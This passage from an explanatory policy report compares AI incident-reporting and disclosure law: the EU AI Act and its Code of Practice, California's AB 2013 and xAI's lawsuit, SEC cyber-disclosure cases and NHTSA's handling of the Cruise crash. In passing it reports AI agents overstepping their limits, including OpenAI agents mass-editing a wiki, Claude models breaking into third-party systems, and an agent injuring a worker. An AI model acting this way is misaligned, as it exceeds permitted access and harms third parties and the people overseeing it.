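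A company doesn't need a Model Report for a model that only its own staff use, because it never puts that model on the market. The three internal models on Anthropic's charts would appear only indirectly, in its plans for future development or in a description of new training methods. The EU is no better than California on this point, since California requires summaries of any assessment of internal use.

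### What signing the Code changes

Samwald and colleagues wrote that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. But the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have judged the Code adequate, so a company that signs can cite it when asked how it meets its obligations. Officials, in turn, can check the company's conduct against a published list.

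A company that has not signed the Code of Practice must still meet all the obligations in Article 55. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it can demonstrate compliance in other ways but must explain why they are adequate.

Punto Informatico reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed it in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

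Suppose a signatory's model and a non-signatory's model each cause a cyberattack that seriously damages property, and both companies report it 12 days after learning of their model's role. The signatory is a week late. The other company has to show only that it reported "without undue delay", and might argue that 12 days was reasonable while it repaired the damage. The Commission could answer that the company's competitors have promised to report within five. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the safety chapter might come to indicate a minimum standard of practice for the whole field. If officials and courts treat it that way, a company will gain less by refusing to sign than it seems to.

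### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act in the same month as the breach. The law firm Cooley identifies the amending act as Regulation 2026/1744, in force since July 27. The amendment left Article 55 and the definition of a serious incident untouched, but changed the status of codes of practice. The Commission could previously approve a code through an implementing act, which is binding legislation. The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) removes that power and has the Commission publish an assessment of whether each code is adequate. According to the preamble, codes have "limited legal effect" and give companies no presumption of conformity.

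The Code will therefore probably remain what it is now, a list that binds companies mainly because they have promised to follow it.

The other relevant changes concern AI systems, meaning finished products, when the same company makes both the product and the model inside it. Reports of serious incidents involving high-risk products of this kind will go to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The office can also inspect premises, question staff and order a company to keep its records, and it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses. These powers were written for supervising products and do not add to the office's powers over the Article 55 duty, which has its own enforcement rules.

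### Enforcement since August

The duty to report has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. The Hugging Face breach happened in the last weeks before that date. A company that reported it late would have broken the law when no one could penalize it, and a fine now would raise the question of whether the new powers cover earlier conduct.

The Commission first used its investigatory powers under the AI Act on August 29. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. In the first, the Commission asked providers about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Each request must state its legal basis, the information required, a deadline,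 and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers fall short, the Commission can evaluate the model itself.

The American state offices lack such powers, and the European fines can also be much larger. Article 101 of the Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the cap is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

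In early September, after news broke that OpenAI's agents had taken over the German wiki, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report on the takeover, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Investigators counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents between May 11 and July 2. A defaced wiki fits the Act's four harms less easily than the break-in at Hugging Face does, so OpenAI either read the definition broadly or reported out of caution. The Code encourages caution by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

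Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. If OpenAI connected the wiki to its own agents then, a report in September was months late, but the report may have been prompt if OpenAI learned of the connection only from the news. Regnier stressed that the Act requires such reports to be accurate about the measures a company proposes.

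By October the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their test incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed this after meeting the Act's panel of scientific experts on October 9. Punto Informatico calls it an investigation, but Hardwareluxx reports that the Commission had only asked for information and had found no violation. Hardwareluxx adds that it was not publicly known whether the letters were simple requests or formal decisions. They may be the same letters as the August requests, since they cover the same topics.

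Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. American officials could eventually get details of a California company's incident this way, even if state law didn't require the company to report it.

### A short law with long guidance

The main advantage of the EU's approach is that officials can revise the details without amending the Act. The Code named cyberattacks a year before the Hugging Face breach, and its drafters could add "date the company became aware" to the list without the European Parliament's approval.

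Guidance is not always quicker to change, though. The drafters needed nine months to write the chapter, and the 2026 amendments took about eight from the Commission's proposal to their entry into force. In a statement published with the Code, the chairs asked for scheduled reviews, perhaps every two years, and for emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. The office would need many staff to read nine-item reports on that many models.

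The drawback of the EU's rules is that they leave borderline cases uncertain. A company that wants to withhold information can argue that its incident didn't cause one of the Act's harms, that the model was still in testing, or that the Code's list is only a suggestion. The first two arguments come from the Act itself, so guidance cannot remove them. The third is weaker, because even without the Code, a company would struggle to explain why the model's name was not "relevant information" about what the model did. In California, a company can point out that the name is not on the state's list.

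An open phrase like "relevant information" works better when the regulator can ask follow-up questions, as the Commission can. New York, Illinois and California would gain little by replacing their four items with such a phrase, because their offices could not force a company to say more. The EU could strengthen its own rule fairly easily by moving a few of the Code's items into Article 55: the dates, the victim, the model and the response. These items are unlikely to go out of date. Meta would then have to report them on the same terms as OpenAI.

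## Training-data summaries and the constitutional limits on compelled detail

California's counterpart to the EU's "relevant information" is the "high-level summary" of training data that AB 2013, signed in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish. The law is a good test of how general a compulsory summary may be, though it doesn't cover incidents or catastrophic risk. Several companies have posted summaries, and one of them, xAI, is suing to stop the state from enforcing the law.

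### Twelve items and an undefined phrase

AB 2013 applies to anyone who has released a generative AI system to Californians since January 1, 2022, whether or not they charge for it. It has no threshold for the size of the company or the model, and it exempts only certain security, aviation and defense systems. Since January 2026, developers have had to post the summary on their websites before each new release or substantial modification. The current text, AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists what the summary must cover:

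1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a general range
4. the types of data points
5. whether the datasets include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information (data about groups of consumers, with identities removed)
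9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
10. the period of collection, and whether collection continues
11. the dates when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a machine generated

The law introduces its list of twelve items with "including, but not limited to", so addressing all twelve may not be enough. But a developer can answer five of them with a yes or no.

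The law does not define "high-level", as Crowell's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out, and it has no provisions protecting trade secrets. According to the law firm ECJ, legislators used the phrase to replace a requirement for a "description of each dataset", which might have let competitors work out what a company had trained on. ECJ still doubts that a single summary of all the data together fulfills the law's purpose, since a bare list of sources wouldn't reveal who supplied which dataset.

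### What the companies posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* consists of five short paragraphs that cover all of OpenAI's systems together, with no separate information about any one model. Anthropic's statement is longer and goes through the law's items in order. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two, notes that neither company identified a specific dataset. xAI also described its sources in broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

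*Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, by Tyler Johnston, quotes many of Anthropic's answers. Johnston's Midas Project also brought the complaints about OpenAI's system cards. The table compares the two companies' answers and shows whether almost any developer of a large model could truthfully post the same words. Tokens are the word fragments that models process.

| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic | True of almost any large model? |
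|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, partners, users, human trainers, synthetic data | Public web pages, commercial providers, users who opted in, labeling services, its own data | Yes |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" | Yes |
| Types | Text, images, audio, audiovisual | Text, images, human preferences, safety and adversarial data | Mostly |
| Copyright | Some data "may be protected" | Some material may be under third parties' rights | Yes |
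| Personal information | May be included | "Incidentally" present in web data | Yes |
| Aggregate consumer information | May be included | May be included, to the extent that the sources contain it | Yes |
| Period of collection | From about 2018, continuing | Varies by model, with a reference to system cards | OpenAI's is specific |
| First use | 2021 | No date | OpenAI's is specific |

OpenAI's answer about purpose also fails the test. The company wrote that data help its systems "better understand human language and the world", which is the purpose of training any language model.

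Three of the items require a company to state whether its data include something, and "may include" doesn't do that. Anthropic's answer on aggregate consumer information is the least informative, because it would be true even if the data contained none. Johnston also argues that "billions" understates Anthropic's data by a factor of at least 10,000, given that Meta trained a 2024 model on 15 trillion tokens. The law allows ranges, so a company can be accurate without being exact. He adds that the statement told readers to look for the collection period in the system card, but the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's latest public model, did not contain it.

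The omissions may be more serious. Court cases revealed that Anthropic had bought books to scan and had downloaded pirated ones, but Johnston found no specific mention of either in its statement. If Anthropic trained any model released since 2022 on those books, even a high-level list of sources should probably include them. Johnston still rates Anthropic's statement as possibly the best of the three.

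He also dislikes the law itself, because its detailed list requires the date of first use but nothing about dangerous content, such as information on biological weapons.

AB 2013 has no penalty clause. The state would probably have to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law, according to Sokhansanj (*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). Sokhansanj noted in January that the attorney general had issued no guidance on how detailed a summary must be.

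### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, which is now called SpaceXAI, sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on December 29, 2025. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have suspended enforcement against the company while the case continued. To get one, it had to show, among other things, that it would probably win in the end. Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court ruled on March 4, 2026, that it had not. His ruling is therefore an estimate of the company's chances, and he repeatedly left room for the evidence to change it.

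#### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without paying for it, and the Supreme Court accepted in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) that a trade secret can be property. xAI argues that its choice of datasets is valuable because nobody else knows it, and that California would destroy that value by making xAI publish the choice, taking its property without payment. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint, in which xAI calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". According to PPC Land, xAI also argues in the complaint that if OpenAI found out xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it.

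That is persuasive for a named dataset, but much less so for a category like "public internet data". Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explains that companies find it easier to claim secrecy for specific instructions, such as a recipe, than for general information. A company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing a new filtering method. Sokhansanj adds that OpenAI and Anthropic complied without apparent difficulty, so xAI would probably have to show why the same level of detail would harm it more.

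The state's lawyers replied that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Bernal criticized the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). On appeal, xAI said that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals.

xAI has a better point about timing. The law reaches back to systems released in 2022, and a company can't avoid a condition on selling in California if it has already made the sale. Hattingh doubts that this is enough, because AI regulation was so new that no developer could reasonably have expected permanent secrecy.

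California's defense of AB 2013 could make the law harder to enforce. Its lawyers tell the court that the law requires only high-level descriptions. If the same office later sued OpenAI over its five paragraphs, OpenAI could quote those briefs.

#### Vagueness

A law can be unconstitutional if people can't tell what it requires of them. xAI objected that AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and that its list of required disclosures is open-ended, so a company can't know what else it must disclose.

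The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of Bernal's answer. He conceded that "high-level summary" was "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but noted that a precise list followed it and that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had held that criteria aren't vague merely because a law gives no list of factors, so an incomplete list was probably enough. Bernal left for later whether data used in "training" differ from data used in "development", since the law uses both words.

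#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak as well as its power to silence one. The outcome depends heavily on which test a court applies:

- Under strict scrutiny, the law must serve a compelling interest and fit it tightly. Few laws survive this.
- Under the intermediate test, from Central Hudson, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
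- Under the lenient test, from Zauderer, the state has wide freedom to require factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service.

xAI wants the first. It argues that California is trying to influence what its chatbot, Grok, says by targeting "biases" in the data. Bernal replied that the language about biases came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and appears nowhere in the statute. He thought the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information for choosing between products. Someone might want to know, for example, whether a developer had trained a model on certain medical data.

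Bernal was tempted by the lenient test but chose the intermediate one, because the Supreme Court has rarely applied the lenient test outside misleading advertising. Under the intermediate test, he found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but not a likelihood. He wrote that evidence might show that high-level summaries are of limited use to consumers, or that the law goes further than necessary.

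Vague summaries could make the law that requires them harder to defend, because a state has to show that a disclosure does some good, and a summary that would fit any model doesn't help anyone choose between models. xAI could use its competitors' statements, and its own, as evidence against the law.

#### The appeal

xAI appealed, and Bernal paused his own case. In its May brief the company argued that the only interest California had asserted was "consumer curiosity", and that Bernal had relied on speculation that the state might prove a better one later, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). Bonta answered in July that the law covers "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)).

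A Ninth Circuit panel heard the appeal on November 18. The judges seemed skeptical of xAI and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). But Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end, Popular AI reports. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the duty to post summaries remains in force.

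A broad ruling for xAI on compelled speech could endanger SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A win for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to other laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose group filed a brief supporting the state, expects the courts to lean toward California.

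### The European template

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on. That phrase is no clearer than California's, but the Act requires the AI Office to provide a template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline", and all providers fill in the same fields.

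Under the template, companies report the size of each kind of data as one of three ranges. They must also list large public datasets, name their web crawlers (programs that copy web pages) and list the top 10% of website domains by amount of data collected, according to PYMNTS. The template protects secrets mainly by limiting what companies must name. If a private dataset was not licensed directly from rightsholders, companies must list it only if its use is already public and can otherwise describe it in general terms, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

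Two of the companies in the California dispute filled in the template this summer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers one model, and SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) also covers an update, Grok 4.6.

| Subject | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | SpaceXAI, Grok 4.5 and 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
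| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, an archive of web pages | None named |
| Crawler | GPTBot | xAI Web Crawler |
| Period of crawling | March 2013 to May 2026 | January 2024 to June 2026 |
| Commercial licenses from rightsholders | "Other" | Yes |
| Main website domains | Categories only | Categories, plus X |
| Released models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | Grok 4.3 |

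Both summaries are far more informative than OpenAI's California page. The dates OpenAI gave in Europe also cast doubt on those it gave in California, where it said it began collecting data in about 2018. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose when the data was collected, even if someone else collected it, and some of Astra's web data dates from 2013, before OpenAI existed.

SpaceXAI published its European summary on August 12, disclosing that it had trained on posts from X and on anonymized data from Cursor, a coding tool. Three weeks later it told the Ninth Circuit that even partial information about sources could help rivals. The company can't claim as secret in California what it has already published in Europe, though it could reply that it kept the valuable details out of the European summary too.

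The template didn't stop companies from answering in generalities. OpenAI filled the space for domain names with descriptions such as "legal and government resources" and answered "Other" where the template has boxes for yes and no. But the template lets anyone spot a missing answer without knowing anything about the model. The Commission can then demand that answer, as it did in August with companies that had published no summary.

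### X Corp. v. Bonta and compelled opinions

A list of datasets is factual. In an earlier case, which Musk's social network X brought against a California law called AB 587, the Ninth Circuit was much less willing to let the state compel opinions.

AB 587 requires large social media companies to publish their terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year. The reports had to include whether and how a company's terms define hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, along with statistics on the posts it had flagged in each category (The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*). In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith, writing for a unanimous panel, reversed a lower court's refusal to block enforcement.

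Smith's panel reasoned that a company's account of what counts as hate speech expresses its views on a disputed subject. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that writing those views into a policy doesn't by itself make them commercial speech. AB 587 also singled out speech by its content, so strict scrutiny applied, and the law went further than its purpose required.

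Smith suggested two narrower rules. One would require a company to disclose whether it moderates certain categories without having to define them, and the other would require it to publish a sample of removed posts without explaining why it removed them (MediaPost's *Court Sides With Musk, Says California Can't Force X To Disclose Content*). Both would give the public facts and let people judge for themselves.

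A developer's estimate of catastrophic risk falls between a dataset's name and a definition of racism. It resembles a safety warning because it concerns the company's own product, and the state has a far stronger reason to require it than consumer curiosity. But it is also a judgment about an uncertain future, and people disagree politically about how dangerous advanced AI is. Requiring only ratings that a company has already written down doesn't fully solve this problem, because X's definitions were also already in its policies.

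### What this means for incident and model reports

Bernal's ruling suggests that a list of required contents helps protect a vague phrase from a vagueness challenge. SB 53 has no such list for its "summaries" of risk assessments. If the attorney general sued over a two-line summary, the company would argue that nothing required it to write more. Amending the statute to require the model's name, the tests and their results would remove most of that argument. A closed list would be safer than AB 2013's open one because it would also answer Judge Forrest's question about where the state's power ends.

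Requiring more detail becomes legally risky when the detail has commercial value. The time an agent broke into a company's network and the name of a model already on sale have almost none, but dataset names and the amount of computing used for an unreleased model may have a great deal. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets. Hattingh thinks SB 53 and New York's law are more secure than AB 2013, both for that reason and because they aim to prevent mass deaths.

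Opinions are the hardest kind of disclosure to compel. A rule requiring every large developer to publish a conclusion about each catastrophic risk would be easier to challenge than a rule requiring test results, even if companies could answer "no conclusion reached". The EU's code of practice requires random samples of a model's answers in reports to regulators, which is close to Smith's suggestion about removed posts.

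California already requires companies to give one opinion in their incident reports, because a company reporting deception by its model has to judge that the model has increased catastrophic risk. The state could instead require the company to describe what the model did and which controls it got past, and let officials decide whether that was a critical safety incident.

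## How regulators have punished vague reports: cyber breaches and the Cruise crash

If companies described what a model did and left officials to classify it, the officials would also have to judge whether the description was complete. Two federal agencies have made that judgment in other industries. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what public companies tell investors, has fined companies for vague accounts of computer break-ins. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which collects reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, penalized the robotaxi company Cruise in 2024 for leaving the worst part of a crash out of its reports.

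### Risks that have already happened

Public companies list what could go wrong in a part of their filings called risk factors. The warning "Hackers could gain access to our systems" is true of any company. If hackers got in last month, the warning is still literally true, but most readers will assume that nobody has got in yet. The SEC treats such a warning as a half-truth. A company that speaks on a subject may not leave out material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, if the omission makes its words misleading.

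The federal appeals court that covers California takes a similar view. In 2021 it let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent, for reporting no material change in its risks after it had found a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network. In 2023 it let a similar case proceed against Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data when a political consultancy already had. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

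Since the end of 2023, companies have also had to report material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for reporting major events, as BCLP's *The SEC is watching* (2024) explains. They must file within four business days of judging an incident material, a judgment they must make without unreasonable delay after discovering it. The filing has to cover the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the business. A company may leave out technical details that would hamper its response. If it doesn't yet know a required fact, it must say so in the filing, then amend the filing within four business days of learning it.

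The rule would miss most of the AI incidents of 2026. It defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized event that endangers the company's own systems or the information on them. If a public company's AI agent broke into a hospital network and left the company's systems unharmed, the company would probably not have to file under Item 1.05, although the hospital's owner might. The rule works better for stolen model weights. California requires a report of such a theft only if somebody dies or is injured, but a public company that had its best model's weights stolen would almost certainly have to tell its shareholders within days.

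### Four settlements in October 2024

In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russia tampered with Orion, a network-monitoring program made by SolarWinds, and used it to enter the systems of SolarWinds' customers. The SEC then investigated public companies that the compromise might have affected, and settled with four of them on October 22, 2024. The blogger Dissent reproduced the agency's announcement in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (2024).

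| Company | What it knew | What it told investors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Two intrusions, in which attackers took gigabytes of data | Cyberattacks were a hypothetical risk | $4 million |
| Avaya | Attackers had reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage, as well as email | Attackers had accessed a "limited number" of email messages | $1 million |
| Check Point | An intrusion into its own systems | Generic warnings about intrusions | $995,000 |
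| Mimecast | Attackers had taken source code and reached encrypted credentials for about 31,000 customers | An attack had happened, without the nature of the code or the number of credentials | $990,000 |

The SEC objected to what Avaya and Mimecast left out when they disclosed their breaches. Unisys and Check Point had not disclosed theirs. According to Holland & Knight's *Undeterred by the SolarWinds Storm* (2024), the SEC alleged that these two companies' risk factors were generic and misleading by omission, but did not allege that they contained anything materially false.

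The SEC went furthest in its case against Check Point. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *The SEC Settles Enforcement Actions with Four Companies for Cyber Disclosure Failures* (2024) notes that the SEC found the company's warning misleading because it was not tailored to the company's own risks, even though it acknowledged that intrusions do occur. An equivalent sentence from an AI developer would be "from time to time our models take unintended actions." Under the SEC's reasoning, a developer that knew of a serious break-in by its own model could not rely on that sentence.

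The four companies neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the SEC accused them of negligence, not deliberate deceit. No court tested the SEC's reasoning. Unisys paid the largest penalty, and the SEC also found fault with the company's internal procedures for passing news of an incident to the people who write its disclosures.

Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, voted against the settlements. They accused the majority of judging the companies with hindsight and relying on details that investors didn't need. They argued that Avaya and Mimecast had told investors about the attacks, and that the attacker's identity or the share of the code stolen mattered only if it changed the effect on the business. They also pointed out that risk factors by nature describe hypothetical events. They warned that if the SEC read them too aggressively, it could find a violation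 in any company's list, and companies would protect themselves by adding trivial incidents.

Experience with the 8-K rule gives the padding argument some support. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to stop filing immaterial incidents under Item 1.05, because investors could not tell which ones mattered. The commissioners' argument is strongest for Check Point, which had acknowledged intrusions and may have had a minor one, and weakest for Unisys, which had lost gigabytes of data and still wrote as if nothing had happened.

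Some of their objections also depend on who reads the disclosure. An investor may not care whether attackers reached credentials for 300 customers or 31,000 if the share price would be the same, but the customers would. AI safety regulators serve people more like the customers, so an omission that is harmless in a securities filing can be serious in an incident report.

### SolarWinds and the SEC since 2025

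The SEC had also sued SolarWinds itself and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* lists the outcome claim by claim. The surviving claims concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website that described practices such as its password rules. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds staff knew the descriptions were untrue.

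Engelmayer held that the company's more general public statements about security could not support a claim because they were puffery, the legal term for talk too vague for anyone to rely on. Check Point, by contrast, had to pay because its words were generic. A vague statement can mislead when it hides a particular event the company knows about, but a court may find that a vague boast contains nothing to disprove. A company that writes "we take safety seriously" therefore runs little legal risk until it has an incident.

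Engelmayer also found that SolarWinds' first 8-K filings, which the company made within days of discovering the hack, were not misleading. He made some allowance for a company writing in a hurry about an event it did not yet understand. That should reassure developers worried about a 72-hour deadline, though it was one judge's view of one set of filings.

In July 2025 the parties told the court that they had reached a settlement in principle, but they never finalized it. On November 20, 2025, the SEC permanently dropped the remaining claims, and the only condition was a waiver of claims against the government, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). In its official notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC called the dismissal an exercise of its discretion that didn't necessarily reflect its position on other matters.

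By then Peirce and Uyeda had been in the majority since the change of administration in January 2025. Fraudulent disclosure about cybersecurity remains a priority for the agency's cyber unit, created in February 2025, but fraud is harder to prove than the negligence the agency alleged in 2024. The Forum piece predicts narrower enforcement, and today's SEC probably would not bring the Check Point case again.

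### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic became subject to these rules when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. In the prospectus it filed in late October, it had to describe its risks, several of which had materialized that summer.

Much of the risk wording in Anthropic's IPO filing is conditional. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports another, that models could gain access to third parties' systems against a user's intentions. Claude models had already done this, so the second warning on its own would repeat Unisys's mistake of describing something that had happened as a hypothetical risk.

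Anthropic avoided the mistake by also describing the break-ins. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that the company disclosed that four of its models had hacked into third-party systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated report, adds that the sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. It also calls these failures previously undisclosed. This seems wrong, because the total matches the three cases from July plus the one Anthropic added in September, and the September case closely resembles one in the filing.

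Anthropic treated misuse by outsiders the same way. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company told investors that in September 2025 it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 targets, and that a few of the intrusions succeeded.

The prospectus is still a poor substitute for an incident report. Anthropic did not name the organizations its models had entered, and investors had little use for the names. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also thinks the company played down the danger and treated alignment problems as ordinary engineering ones. Securities law would rarely apply to that complaint because it is about emphasis. The law also would not require Anthropic to mention the false murder tip in Philadelphia, which was too small to matter to the value of a company worth over a trillion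 dollars.

Anthropic nevertheless had a strong reason to be specific. Investors who buy in a public offering can sue the company over a materially misleading prospectus without proving intent, whereas SB 53's ban on misleading statements excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith. Investors can also sue whether or not the SEC acts, and nobody has an equivalent right under the three state AI laws.

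### How automated-vehicle crash reports work

Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, companies don't have to judge whether a crash matters. The agency issued the order in June 2021 and has amended it three times. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028. In its 2026 request to keep collecting the reports, *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency treats this version as the one in force.

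The order covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving, at least in some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance steers and brakes while a human stays responsible. The order applies to the manufacturers and operators on an attached list, from Ford to small software startups, and it covers prototypes on public roads as well as cars on sale.

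A company owes a report within five days if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and the crash had one of these results:

- a death
- a trip to the hospital for any person
- a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user"
- an air bag deployment
- for automated driving systems, a vehicle that had to be towed

The company must report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems, such as one with more than $1,000 of property damage, by the 15th of the following month.

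Under the order, the system only has to have been on, or someone has to have tried and failed to switch it on. Nobody has to establish that the software caused the crash. The deadline starts when the company has "notice," meaning it has learned of a crash from any source, including a news story or a customer's claim, even if it has not verified the facts.

The report is a web form, and the company must complete every field. The fields cover the vehicle identification number, the time and place, whether the automation was on, the worst injury alleged and how the vehicle was moving before the crash. The form also includes a written narrative. A company that doesn't know an answer must explain why and supply the answer later.

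If a company receives materially new or different information about any of nine fields, including the narrative, after filing a five-day report, it must file an updated report by the 15th of the next month. The update must stand on its own, without referring to the earlier report. A company that fails to report on time, fully or truthfully can face penalties of $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

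These rules would work quite differently from California's in the case of the agent that restarted a conveyor belt and broke a worker's wrist on March 2, 2027. If the worker went to the hospital and the company heard of the injury on March 9, its report would be due on March 14, a Sunday, since the five-day deadline does not move for weekends. The report would have to name the system and either state the cause or give a reason for leaving it blank. If the company learned on March 20 that two other workers had been hurt, it would have to file a complete new report by April 15.

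### The Cruise crash

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet, pinned underneath, at up to about 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

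NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) was in force at the time and required faster reporting than the current order. Cruise filed its first report the next day. In the narrative, Cruise said that the Nissan threw the pedestrian in front of the Cruise car, which braked hard and hit her, and that an ambulance took her away. It did not mention that the car then moved again and dragged her.

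Every sentence in that narrative may have been accurate, but a reader would have concluded that the car had responded as well as it could to a crash caused by another driver. The narrative left out the seconds in which a decision by Cruise's own software injured the pedestrian.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew of the dragging before the company met officials on October 3, according to an investigation by a law firm Cruise had hired. The lawyers found that employees had relied on a video of the crash to show officials the dragging instead of pointing it out. A poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing the end of the video. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, that it learned of the dragging from another government agency, and that it got the full recording only on October 13. Cruise disputed this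 account.

Cruise's ten-day report should have corrected the omission. NHTSA (2021) had explained that the one-day report was meant to give the agency prompt notice, and the ten-day report to give companies more time to gather the same information. Cruise's ten-day report also left out the dragging.

| Date | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers |
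| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 30, 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra oversight, with a plan to correct Cruise's reporting |
| November 14, 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine, and a three-year agreement to defer prosecution |

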